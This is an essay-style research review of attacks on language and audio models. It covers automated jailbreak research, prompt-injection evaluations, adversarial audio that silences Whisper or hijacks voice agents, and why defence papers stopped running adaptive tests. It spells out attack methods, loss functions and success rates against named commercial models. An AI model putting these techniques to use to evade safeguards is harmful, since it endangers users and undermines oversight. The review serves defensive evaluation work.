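A year later, AI agents were improving attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of existing attack programs, their past results and a fixed amount of computation, and let them write new programs. Against a safety model released by OpenAI, the best new program succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests that were not used to develop it, while none of more than 30 existing methods exceeded 50%. The agents had full access to the target's internals. Some programs developed on unrelated models also worked against MetaSecAlign. *Claudini* proposes that any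 new defence should at least be tested with this kind of automated research.

*AutoRISE* (2026) applies the same idea to black-box jailbreaks. An agent repeatedly rewrites an attack program and keeps the changes that raise the score three automated judges give it, so the result is only as trustworthy as the judges. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) looked for weaknesses in AI agents already on the market. With one attempt per case, its attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search.

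These tools address the main practical excuse for weak tests, which is that strong ones take a lot of work to design. But an agent may fail to break a defence simply because it is a poor attacker.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) describes an agent that tried to extract secrets from a language model and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each revealed all three of their secrets, the first two within ten rounds.

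The exception was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Like the planning systems that Nasr and colleagues set aside, it does not depend on a model's judgement. Checking for secrets is also easier than checking for dangerous advice, because the defender knows exactly which secrets to look for but cannot list in advance every form that dangerous advice might take.

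Researchers who propose new defences have also begun to change how they test them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested each combination of model and defence with a separate attacking model trained against it. This is close to what the 2019 guide recommended, though researchers are still testing their own defences.

*RAISED*, a defence against prompt injection published in October 2026, shows how difficult adaptive testing can be even for researchers who want to do it. *RAISED* tested its defence against a recent adaptive attack, using the attack's original code. In most cases the attack never came close enough to success to receive a reward it could learn from. In 2018 Yang and colleagues had treated a failed attack on their speech detector as a sign of the detector's strength. *RAISED* states that "a failed optimization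 run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks.

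## 2022 to 2026: attacks on language models that listen

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed speech and handled background noise and unfamiliar recordings unusually well. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) asked whether it handled noise designed by an attacker equally well.

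They compared it with a recogniser of similar design from the SpeechBrain toolkit, which had learned from a much smaller collection of audiobooks. The table gives word error rates on 75 recordings from that collection:

| Noise added to the recording | SpeechBrain | Whisper "small" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Random, as strong as the speech | 89.1% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial, 35 dB weaker than the speech | 75.9% | 75.4% |

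The adversarial noise had about 1/3,000 the energy of the random noise. Whisper's training helped a lot against random noise but not at all against the attack. Larger versions of Whisper did better, though the largest still got 45% of words wrong.

Olivier and Raj also made Whisper output a chosen sentence, using a version of Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack and the same target, "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The original attack worked poorly because the first token of the transcript was hard to change, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss. The new version succeeded on 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, but these figures are rough because there were only 17 recordings. They write that they counted only changes at least 30 dB weaker than the speech, but they report an average of 26.6 dB for the largest model.

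Whisper's multilingual versions identify the language before transcribing, and an even fainter change to the audio could also make them choose the wrong one. In Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data, this pushed the error rate above 100%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

### A sound that ends the transcript

Unlike DeepSpeech, Whisper generates its transcript one token at a time, much as a chatbot generates an answer. Each token depends on the recording and on the tokens before it. Whisper stops when it produces a special end token, which does not correspond to any sound.

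Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a sound that would make this token come first. They wanted one clip $s$ that they could put in front of any recording $x_j$, so they maximised

$$\prod_j P(\text{end} \mid s \oplus x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s_i| \le 0.02,$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two sounds and the samples $s_i$ could otherwise range from −1 to 1. The clip lasted 0.64 seconds. They made a separate clip for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on new recordings. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty, while a random clip of the same length had no effect. The failures were mostly long recordings, and even those lost more than 40% of their words.

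The clips also silenced more than 92% of recordings from three other collections. They were less reliable when Whisper translated speech instead of transcribing it. For the largest model tested, success ranged from 10.5% for French to 50.7% for German. A clip was unlikely to work on a Whisper model it had not been built for, although the researchers could build a single clip for several models.

Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output nothing in 2018. Raina and colleagues cite the 2018 paper but call silencing the model "a targeted objective not before considered". Their advance was a single short clip that silenced the model on almost any recording. An uploader could use it to hide hateful speech from automatic moderation, or a caller could use it to keep a conversation private.

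### With and without a transcript

There are two main ways to build a chatbot that listens. A cascaded system puts a speech recogniser in front of an ordinary language model, which receives only the transcript. An end-to-end system converts the sound into numbers that the language model processes directly, alongside any text. The end-to-end design is faster and preserves information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice.

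A cascaded system has the weaknesses of both its parts. An attacker can make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, but that sentence must still get past the language model's training, and a text filter can inspect it before it reaches the model. An end-to-end system may have no transcript to inspect, and the sound can influence the answer without containing any words.

*AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested existing text jailbreaks read aloud by a speech synthesiser. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate was 42.7% on text models and 9.1% on end-to-end audio models. Many of the prompts were too long for a common audio encoder, which accepts at most 30 seconds. Gibberish suffixes also failed against the cascaded system, because the synthesiser could not pronounce some symbols and the recogniser did not reproduce the invented words.

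Harmful requests with no jailbreak usually worked better when spoken than when typed. The researchers suggest that safety training had covered text more thoroughly than speech.

### Gradient search works again

An attacker with access to an end-to-end model's internals can compute gradients from the answer back to the sound wave. Each audio sample can change by a tiny amount, so the attack avoids the main difficulty of searching over text tokens, which is that they are discrete.

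*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on four audio models that a team at Amazon had built and trained to refuse harmful requests. The team recorded people reading 180 such requests, then searched for changes to the audio that would make a model begin its reply by agreeing, as in the 2023 suffix attack. These changes worked on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had originally handled safely, whereas random noise worked on at most 7.3%. The changes had roughly a millionth of the energy of the speech.

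No search took more than 100 steps, far fewer than the suffix attack on text used. This may be partly because the targets were fairly small models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves.

Some audio models contain a step that blocks gradients. SpeechGPT, for example, matches the features of each stretch of sound to the nearest of a fixed set of points and passes only that point's number to the language model. A slight change in the sound usually leaves the number unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Kang, Xu and Li (2024) call this "gradient shattering" in *AdvWave*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described shattered gradients in 2018, but *AdvWave* does not cite their paper.

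The solution in *AdvWave* has two stages. The first searches for a sequence of centres that would produce the desired answer. The second looks for a sound whose features fall near those centres. If $x$ is the feature vector for one stretch of sound and $c_k$ is the wanted centre, the second stage minimises

$$\max\Bigl(\|x-c_k\|^2 - \min_{i \ne k}\|x-c_i\|^2 + \alpha,\; 0\Bigr).$$

(The paper prints a second maximum where the minimum should be, so the loss as printed could reach zero even when another centre was nearer.) Suppose there are two centres, at 3 and 5, and the feature is 3.4. The model chooses the centre at 3, and a small nudge does not change that choice. If the attacker wants the centre at 5 and $\alpha$ is 1, the loss is $2.56 - 0.16 + 1 = 3.4$. It falls steadily as the feature increases and reaches zero at 4.25, past the midpoint of 4.

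Kang and colleagues also adapted the agreeable opening to how each model normally starts its answers. The attack succeeded on 60% of 520 harmful requests against SpeechGPT, 88% against Qwen2-Audio and 75% against Llama-Omni, according to an automated judge. The Llama-Omni result is less impressive because that model answered 52% of the requests without any attack.

### Playing the attack in a room

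These attacks used audio files, but Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played theirs aloud in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They argue that a jailbreak often harms nobody directly, because only the attacker sees the answer, but a noise in a public place could make strangers' devices delete calendar events or send money.

They built noises of two or four seconds that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by a command of that kind. As files, the noises worked every time. The researchers then played noises from a laptop, recorded them with an iPhone and gave the recordings to the model. The success rate depended on which random distortions they had included in the search:

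| Distortions included in the search | Success through the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and added noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

CommanderSong had added random noise to its search in 2018, and Qin and colleagues had used simulated rooms in 2019. Sadasivan and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner but neither of these papers. They did find a useful variation. Hiding random frequency bands, a technique from the training of speech recognisers, made the largest difference.

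The percentages come from only ten outputs per setting, and the researchers do not give the distance between laptop and phone. The model also only had to write the command as its reply, and it was not connected to a calendar or bank account. The researchers note that a real assistant might have a separate wake-word detector or require a password for payments.

*AudioJailbreak* studied a different attack, in which someone plays a sound just after another person finishes speaking to the assistant. The paper calls this a jailbreak, but the attacker is an outsider and the victim is the user, as in a prompt injection. The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so the search for an effective sound averaged the loss over several questions. A sound built for a single question almost never worked on others, while one built with five questions at each step of the search succeeded at least 73%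 of the time on Qwen-Audio.

For playback in a room, the search also averaged over simulated echoes. Without them the sounds never worked, even though the attacker could make them as loud as the audio format allowed. With them, success fell with distance. The ranges below cover eight models, and each sound had ten tries:

| Distance | Success per try | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
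| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

In these tests, the attacker only had to make the model answer an innocent question with a fixed, rude refusal. That is easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, and it does limited damage. The tests still show that the method from 2019 works on much larger models.

### What people nearby would notice

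Peri and colleagues cite the earlier work on auditory masking but consider masking unnecessary because their changes are already so faint. That is plausible, though they report no listening test.

*AudioJailbreak* returned to the goal of the 2016 hidden voice commands, hiding the meaning of a sound instead of the sound itself. The researchers built attacks from music, noises such as birdsong, harmless speech and speech played at double speed. Thirty listeners then judged whether clips contained an instruction, though they heard only three clips of each kind. In about 90% of judgements on the music and sound effects, they heard no instruction. In 65% of those on the fast speech, they heard one but found it too unclear to understand. Most of the disguised attacks also scored close to zero when the researchers transcribed them with Whisper and ran the text through OpenAI's moderation service,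 which scores harmful content from 0 to 1. Speech at double speed scored 0.35, but at triple speed the score fell to 0.02 and the attack worked just as well.

The attacks in *AdvWave* sounded like a car horn or a barking dog, but the paper's evidence doesn't fully support its abstract's claim that they are "indistinguishable from natural sounds". They scored about 0.71 on a stealth measure that averages human ratings with two measurements of the signal, compared with 1 for an unaltered recording. The noise also followed the harmful request, which was in plain speech that anyone nearby could hear, though this matters little if the attacker is the person speaking.

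### Closed models

Attacks built by gradient search still transferred poorly. In *SpeechGuard*, audio changes built for one of the team's models worked on another at most 19.5% of the time. Against SpeechGPT they succeeded 6% to 10% of the time, less than the 20% to 22% for random noise. The noise test allowed three attempts per recording, which slightly favors noise in the comparison, but there is no sign that the gradient search helped.

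Kang and colleagues found that sounds optimised on SpeechGPT had little effect on the speech version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then had a language model rewrite each request, and a synthesiser read it aloud, until GPT-4o complied. This worked on 99% of 330 requests, with no more than 30 queries each. They gave both methods the same name, but the second is an ordinary text jailbreak, similar to PAIR, in spoken form.

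That success seems to conflict with the 9.1% average for spoken text jailbreaks in *AudioJailbreak*. The results probably differ because those prompts had been written in advance for text models, whereas Kang and colleagues revised theirs using GPT-4o's responses.

The optimised sounds in *AudioJailbreak* never got GPT-4o to answer a harmful request. They made it give the rude refusal at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on which model the researchers had used to build the sounds. In this test the sounds still contained a plainly spoken instruction to give that reply, which probably contributed to the result even though the researchers excluded cases that succeeded without an attack.

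### Defences that add noise

Peri and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to every recording before the model receives it, to drown out an attacker's subtle changes to the audio. At the two strongest settings, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from above 90% to between 0% and 2.5%. When the researchers adapted the attack to account for the defence, its success rate against one defended model rose from 2.5% to 68.2%.

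The adapted changes were much louder, only 10 dB quieter than the speech instead of 60 dB. That is a disadvantage for an attacker who has to avoid attention, but *SpeechGuard* is about people who want a harmful answer for themselves, and they have no reason to keep the noise down. The search also stopped after 100 steps, and *SpeechGuard* acknowledges that a longer one might succeed more often.

The main text calls the defence "a viable solution" with minimal effect on usefulness, and mentions the adaptive attack without its success rate. That rate, 68.2%, appears in an appendix, as does the finding that noise reduced one model's share of helpful answers from 81% to 69%. The 2016 paper on hidden voice commands presented its detector in much the same way.

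Olivier and Raj had tried a similar defence on a small version of Whisper. Random noise cut the error rate from 90.3% to 35.6% under attack, but raised it from 3.4% to 9.6% on ordinary speech. They do not say whether they adapted the attack to the noise.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested their attacks against audio processing that they had not included in the search for those attacks. Either changing the sampling rate or compressing the sound with a neural network called EnCodec stopped all the attacks recorded through the air. They warn that an attacker could include these steps in the search, but they did not test this. Attacks adapted to similar kinds of processing had already worked in 2018.

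The table compares the six studies. "Not reported" means that the paper gives no such test.

| Study | Use of older audio work | Played through the air | Closed models | Defence tested adaptively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier and Raj | Adapts the 2018 attack | No | Not reported | Unclear |
| Raina and colleagues | Cites much of it; no listening test reported | Not reported | Not reported | No defence tested |
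| Peri and colleagues | Cites masking but does not use it; no listening test reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, 68.2% success |
| Kang and colleagues | Cites several attacks; uses human ratings | Not reported | GPT-4o: optimised sounds did poorly, rewritten speech 99% | No defence tested |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Cites the 2018 attack; no listening test reported | Yes | Not reported | No |
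| *AudioJailbreak* | Uses simulated rooms and a listening test | Yes | GPT-4o: 0% for harmful requests, 13–34% for a rude reply | No |

The lack of adaptive tests matters less when an unadapted attack already beats the defence. In *AudioJailbreak*, the sounds played after a user's question still worked more than 90% of the time when the audio was compressed or noise was added. But showing the model examples of refusals cut the success rate of attacks disguised as harmless speech from 100% to 10%, and nobody tried to adapt the attack to this defence.

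### Voice agents in 2026

Research in 2026 has continued on both spoken persuasion and engineered sound. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only speak to the model, and uses generated speech rather than gradients to steer it towards a forbidden answer.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) attacks agents that act for a user by hiding instructions in a sound that plays while the user is talking. The sound is meant to seem like harmless noise to people. The attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to finish, but the hidden instruction has to work despite the user's much stronger voice.

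Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence of a practical threat in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Their attacker controls only the audio and does not know what the user will say. When a model blocks the gradient by converting sound into tokens, the attack estimates it by sampling. They also train each sound in many contexts and push the model to pay more attention to it. The attack made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure carry out actions the user had not authorised.

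## Why the earlier lessons did not carry over

Nearly all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020 came with an adaptive attack by their own inventors, though those attacks were often flawed. From 2023, many people who proposed defences for language models tested them only with existing attacks. Flawed adaptive attacks were already common, so the main question is why many later researchers did not attempt any.

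In 2018 Athalye and colleagues clearly stated the rule that anyone proposing a defence should attempt an adaptive attack after settling every detail of the defence, and another if they then change it. They compared this final attack to test data in machine learning, which researchers hold back until they have finished building a model. A static test set lacks that protection because the inventors can see it while they build the defence.

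### How big the break was

No survey seems to have counted how many papers on language model defences include an adaptive test, so the share cannot be compared with the figure for 2020. The criticism that these defences are poorly tested rests mostly on the judgement of people who break them. Nasr and colleagues wrote that most language model defences were no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks, and cited eight works that reused fixed sets of prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's own model, makes a similar complaint about many academic tests. It cites the 2019 guide and the 2020 re-tests, and describes adaptive attacks on Gemini's defences.

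Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences of AI agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They believed they were the first to try adaptive attacks on the safety of agents. Greshake and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection two years earlier.

The nearest thing to a survey, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider subject. It reviewed 72 papers on language models from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine common faults, such as testing a model on data it might have seen in training, and only 15.7% of the faults were discussed in the papers. This is good evidence of careless experiments in general. But the nine faults do not include a missing adaptive test, and many of the papers are about using language models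 to find bugs in ordinary software.

Nasr and colleagues called the state of adaptive testing "strictly worse" than a decade earlier. That is probably too harsh, since almost none of the defences in the 2017 study of detectors had faced an adaptive test either. Jain and colleagues ran such tests on language models in 2023, as did SmoothLLM, though some of their attacks were weak. Unlike their predecessors, researchers who skipped the test in 2023 could have read the 2019 guide.

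### Problems that are harder to define

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame the problems themselves. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

In the standard image problem, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Without that limit, the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, which would change the right answer. With a jailbreak, the developer wants the model to withhold a harmful answer whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. But if every prompt is allowed, some successes reveal no interesting weakness, such as when a user types out a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

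Deciding whether an answer is harmful is also difficult, and researchers usually leave it to an automated judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence can score well simply because it resembles the judge. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge detects only 80 of them. A filter that misses the same 20 would block the other 80, and the judge would then detect no successful attacks even though 20 harmful answers reached the user.

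Closed models add another difficulty, because companies can change them without notice. Evertz and colleagues hid a secret key in a model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on the next version. If a researcher took the undefended rate from the second version but tested a defence on the first, a defence that did nothing would seem to cut successful attacks by about 71%. In 73.6% of the 72 papers, the details were too vague to identify the exact model throughout.

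Hidden voice commands suggest that vague goals were not the main cause of weak testing. They had no limit on the attacker either, and many of them targeted closed commercial products. But part of the goal was clear, because researchers could easily tell whether the phone had carried out a command, even though it was hard to measure whether people understood it. They still tested the filter and the classifier from 2016 only on commands that nobody had adapted to those defences.

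Prompt injection offers a second check. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email its user did not authorise, and that some benchmarks measure success precisely. Yet Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign, two defences against prompt injection, looked strong until someone tried adaptive attacks, so a clear measure of success didn't prevent misleading tests.

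The greater difficulty of defining a successful attack explains why results are noisy and hard to compare, and why testers cannot easily tell when an attack has been thorough enough. But it is a poor explanation for why testers replay old prompts, since responses to old prompts are no easier to score than responses to new ones.

### A search that lost its power

A second explanation is that researchers lost their best tool, gradient descent. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk given to alignment researchers in about 2024, Carlini said of image classifiers, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." This had surprised Carlini, whose background is in computer security, where people have to look for bugs one by one because they can't run gradient descent on a compiled program to list them.

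Nasr and colleagues make the same comparison. In most of computer security, the best attacks come from people using software to help them. Research on images was an exception, because once a tester had adapted the search program to a defence, the program could find attacks largely by itself. When researchers turned to language models, they kept relying on automatic search even though it no longer worked as well, so running a standard attack on a new defence became a much weaker test. Carlini told the alignment researchers that an image defence took two days to assess, and that probably nobody in the world knew how to do the same for a language model.

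Some researchers openly defended a lower standard. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that the field had already learned most of what it could from testing image models against attackers with full knowledge of the model, who almost always win, but that it could still learn something from such tests on text. They also thought that defences that rely on keeping a model's internals secret deserved more attention, and gave Apple's Face ID as a commercial example.

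Better text searches soon weakened the argument. But it was a considered argument from people who cited the earlier failures, so it is hard to believe that everybody had simply forgotten them.

Weak search algorithms still leave much unexplained, because anyone can attack a chatbot by typing. Nasr and colleagues advise people who invent a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since they know it best. This takes no special hardware, and it didn't require a better algorithm in 2023.

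Audio language models are another reason for doubt. Gradient search works well on them, at least when the attacker can see inside the model, so researchers had the old tool again. Yet in the three studies described earlier that tried defences on these models, only Peri and colleagues adapted their attack to a defence. Three studies are too few to settle the matter, but having the tool was clearly not enough to make researchers use it this way.

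### New researchers and young bibliographies

The public release of ChatGPT brought many new people into the subject, and they may not have read the older work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) calls the general problem "citational amnesia", the tendency to cite too little good work from more than a few years ago. It explains that nobody can measure this directly, because experts would have to decide which old papers were good and relevant. Researchers can, however, measure the age of the papers that a field cites.

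Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, measured the age of citations in about 300,000 papers from 2013 to 2022. In research on language, the average age of a cited paper fell from 10.9 years to 6.15, and the share of citations to work at least ten years old fell from 14% to below 4%. They attribute the change to the speed of the field rather than to a bias against old work.

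A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that a field publishes $g$ times as many papers each year as the year before, and that authors cite earlier papers at random. The number of papers from $k$ years ago is then proportional to $g^{-k}$, and the average age of a citation is

$$\frac{\sum_{k \ge 1} k\,g^{-k}}{\sum_{k \ge 1} g^{-k}} = \frac{g}{g-1}.$$

With growth of 10% a year, the average age is 11 years. The number of language papers in the collection grew about 32-fold in nine years, or 47% a year, which gives an average age of about three years. The actual average was twice that. The calculation is rough because some of the growth came from researchers who had previously published elsewhere, but a fast-growing field would be expected to have a young bibliography even if nobody forgot anything.

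The comparison with computer vision is stronger evidence against this explanation. Between 2018 and 2020, when adaptive tests became normal for image defences, vision researchers cited papers that were about six years old on average. In 2022, language researchers cited papers of almost the same average age. The papers that mattered were also recent, since the 2019 guide was only four years old when Zou and colleagues published their suffix attack.

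Citations in some neighbouring areas have become even more recent. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that 68.5% of citations in papers on automated judges are to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on other ways of evaluating text. Anyone who read only the newest work in 2025 would have missed the whole history of image defences. But these figures are for judges, and there seem to be no equivalent figures for defences.

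### The same people on both sides

The overlap in authorship is stronger evidence against simple ignorance. David Wagner and Nicholas Carlini both co-wrote *Hidden Voice Commands* in 2016, the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, the study that broke ten detectors and the study that exposed gradient masking. Wagner later co-wrote StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two defences against prompt injection. Carlini was one of the five main contributors to the 2025 study that broke them both, as was Chawin Sitawarin, who had co-written StruQ.

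Other speech researchers moved to language model research, including Lea Schönherr and Thorsten Eisenhofer, who worked together on the speech defence *Dompteur* and later helped write *Chasing Shadows*.

StruQ and MetaSecAlign share an author with the earlier work, so their teams could have learned the history by asking a colleague. This does not prove that the lessons shaped the experiments, because author lists do not show who designed the tests. But if these defences still failed, other teams probably needed more than a list of papers to read.

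### What a strong test costs its author

The need to publish gives researchers a reason not to test their own defences too hard. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, while a defence is expected to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. A reasonable inference is that researchers who run a strong adaptive test on their own defence may end up with nothing to publish, while a weaker test would give them better-looking results.

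Zhang also classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The survey of attacks on speech by Abdullah and colleagues cites 39 attack papers and 20 defence papers. A survey of jailbreak guardrails, which are filters and similar safeguards, cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers. These counts depend heavily on each survey's scope, so they cannot show that language researchers prefer defences, but they do show that outsiders had plenty of defences to re-test by 2025.

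Even in the years of work on images, few people re-tested old defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper did so for every ten that proposed new defences. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) counted more than 50 defences from leading machine learning conferences that adaptive attacks had beaten, but they thought a similar wave of re-tests was unlikely for language models. Because the models are expensive to run and the searches are inefficient, they expected many researchers to lack the money or the motive.

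Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences later the same year, but this does not clearly refute the forecast. Their team included people from three large AI companies and offered prizes to attackers, which shows how much a thorough re-test could require. Some later attacks cost far less to run, including the automated one on Claude's classifiers.

### How much there was to forget

Perhaps the earlier field had few lessons to offer. In 2020, researchers who tested their own defences with adaptive attacks were still missing serious weaknesses, and speech researchers had proposed few defences to learn from.

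Carlini gave the alignment researchers a more recent example, an image defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When Carlini ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. The attack was following the gradient in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

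Adversarial examples were the problem researchers understood best, after more than 9,000 papers, yet the strongest defences had hardly improved. In 2020, the best accuracy under attack on the standard collection of small photographs was rising so steadily that Carlini thought it might reach about 90% within a few years, but it levelled off.

Researchers in the field had still learned that training a model on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones, and that adversarial training works better when it searches for new attacks throughout. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness to new attacks in StruQ, MetaSecAlign and circuit breakers, which all trained models on example attacks and whose protection did not extend to adaptive ones.

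The field could not easily pass on the skill of designing attacks. Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, and designed an attack around the most promising one. An inventor can follow a checklist with these steps and still lack the ideas for a good attack. That explains why adaptive tests kept failing to find weaknesses, both before and after 2022, but not why so many people stopped running them.

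### Comparing the explanations

The main cases differ in ways that help to separate the explanations:

| Case | Clear measure of success | Limited attacker | Strong automatic search | Adaptive tests by inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defences re-tested in 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Image defences re-tested in 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| Hidden voice commands, 2016 | For the device, but not for listeners | No | Slow, and only with full knowledge of the model | None |
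| Prompt injection, 2023 to 2025 | Usually | No | No | No count, often missing |
| Jailbreaks, 2023 to 2025 | No | No | No | No count, often missing |

The first two rows are the most informative. Over three years, the share of inventors who tried an adaptive attack went from almost none to nearly all, while the problem and the tool stayed the same. Researchers' expectations of one another did change, after a series of public failures and a guide on what to do. Such habits belong to a community and its reviewers, so they do not automatically follow a few experienced people into a larger and newer field.

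The evidence therefore best supports the view that the expectation of adaptive testing failed to spread, and that weak search methods for finding attacks made it easier to drop. In 2020, someone who invented a defence and ran a standard attack on it with a few changes had a reasonable chance of finding a weakness. In 2023, the same effort usually found nothing, so the defence seemed to work. Vague definitions of harm then made the mistakes harder to notice. This explanation is a judgement, because there are so few cases and no count of adaptive tests.

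If this explanation is right, the expectation should return as failures accumulate, and there are signs that it has begun to. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) starts from the difference between static and adaptive tests. It reports the most successful attack of each kind against each of several existing defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than most that Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps because the adaptive attacks were weaker or the static ones stronger.

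### Is the field really stuck?

*Position* discusses several objections to its pessimism. One is that researchers are finally working on the right problem. Mistaking a cat for guacamole harms nobody, and tiny changes to pixels were always a stand-in for more realistic attacks. Researchers could have set a similar problem for language models, such as letting the attacker add only a few words. They chose instead to study what attackers can actually do, and progress may be slower as a result.

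Much of this is persuasive, and the history of attacks on speech recognition supports it, since playing commands to a phone through a loudspeaker was a more realistic threat than altering a photograph. Rando and colleagues accept that studying real weaknesses is worthwhile even when nobody can define harm exactly. They ask researchers to say whether a paper is about a practical danger or about scientific understanding, and to use precisely defined problems when the aim is understanding. But the need for realism doesn't justify static tests, because real attackers adapt.

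A related objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. A defence could therefore look for signs of the forbidden content inside the model, as circuit breakers do. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

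Companies take the more practical approach of combining safeguards until attacks become rare, so no single layer has to be perfect. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. Constitutional Classifiers and account bans can slow attackers down, which protects the public even if an expert eventually succeeds.

The arithmetic of stacking defenses assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, but an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that get past every layer at once. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Rando and colleagues worry that outsiders cannot properly test complicated and secret systems. They accept that such systems have protected users, but think they may seem safer while being less well understood.

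Layers that do not rely on recognising malicious text are more promising. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The database then could not read the user's text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from other text in this way, but ordinary program code can still check what an agent is about to do, whatever the agent has read.

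Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested one system of this kind, Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. Progent cut the average success rate of existing attacks on a small Qwen model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but this attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard ones. The researchers call the result "one small-scale data point" and warn that the evidence for most systems of this type still comes from static benchmarks.

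The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Many measurements support this, and Rando and colleagues concede that it may be true of typical attacks, but they doubt that the worst case has improved much. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues quote, illustrate both points. Automated prompt injections against the model in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

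If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, so some cases were much harder to attack than the average suggests. This is progress, but repeated attempts still succeeded in most cases.

### Choosing problems that researchers can measure

Carlini advised the alignment researchers to learn from this history and choose their problems carefully, and expects any safety method that depends on solving adversarial examples to fail. The warning applies to accidents as well as malicious users. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, it is unlikely to happen by chance, so an attacker's best effort is also a good estimate of the worst that could happen by accident.

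After the talk, Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, since an attacker can adjust far fewer numbers in a prompt than in an image. But he thought it would be harder to prove that a defence works, and that researchers might solve the problem without being able to tell.

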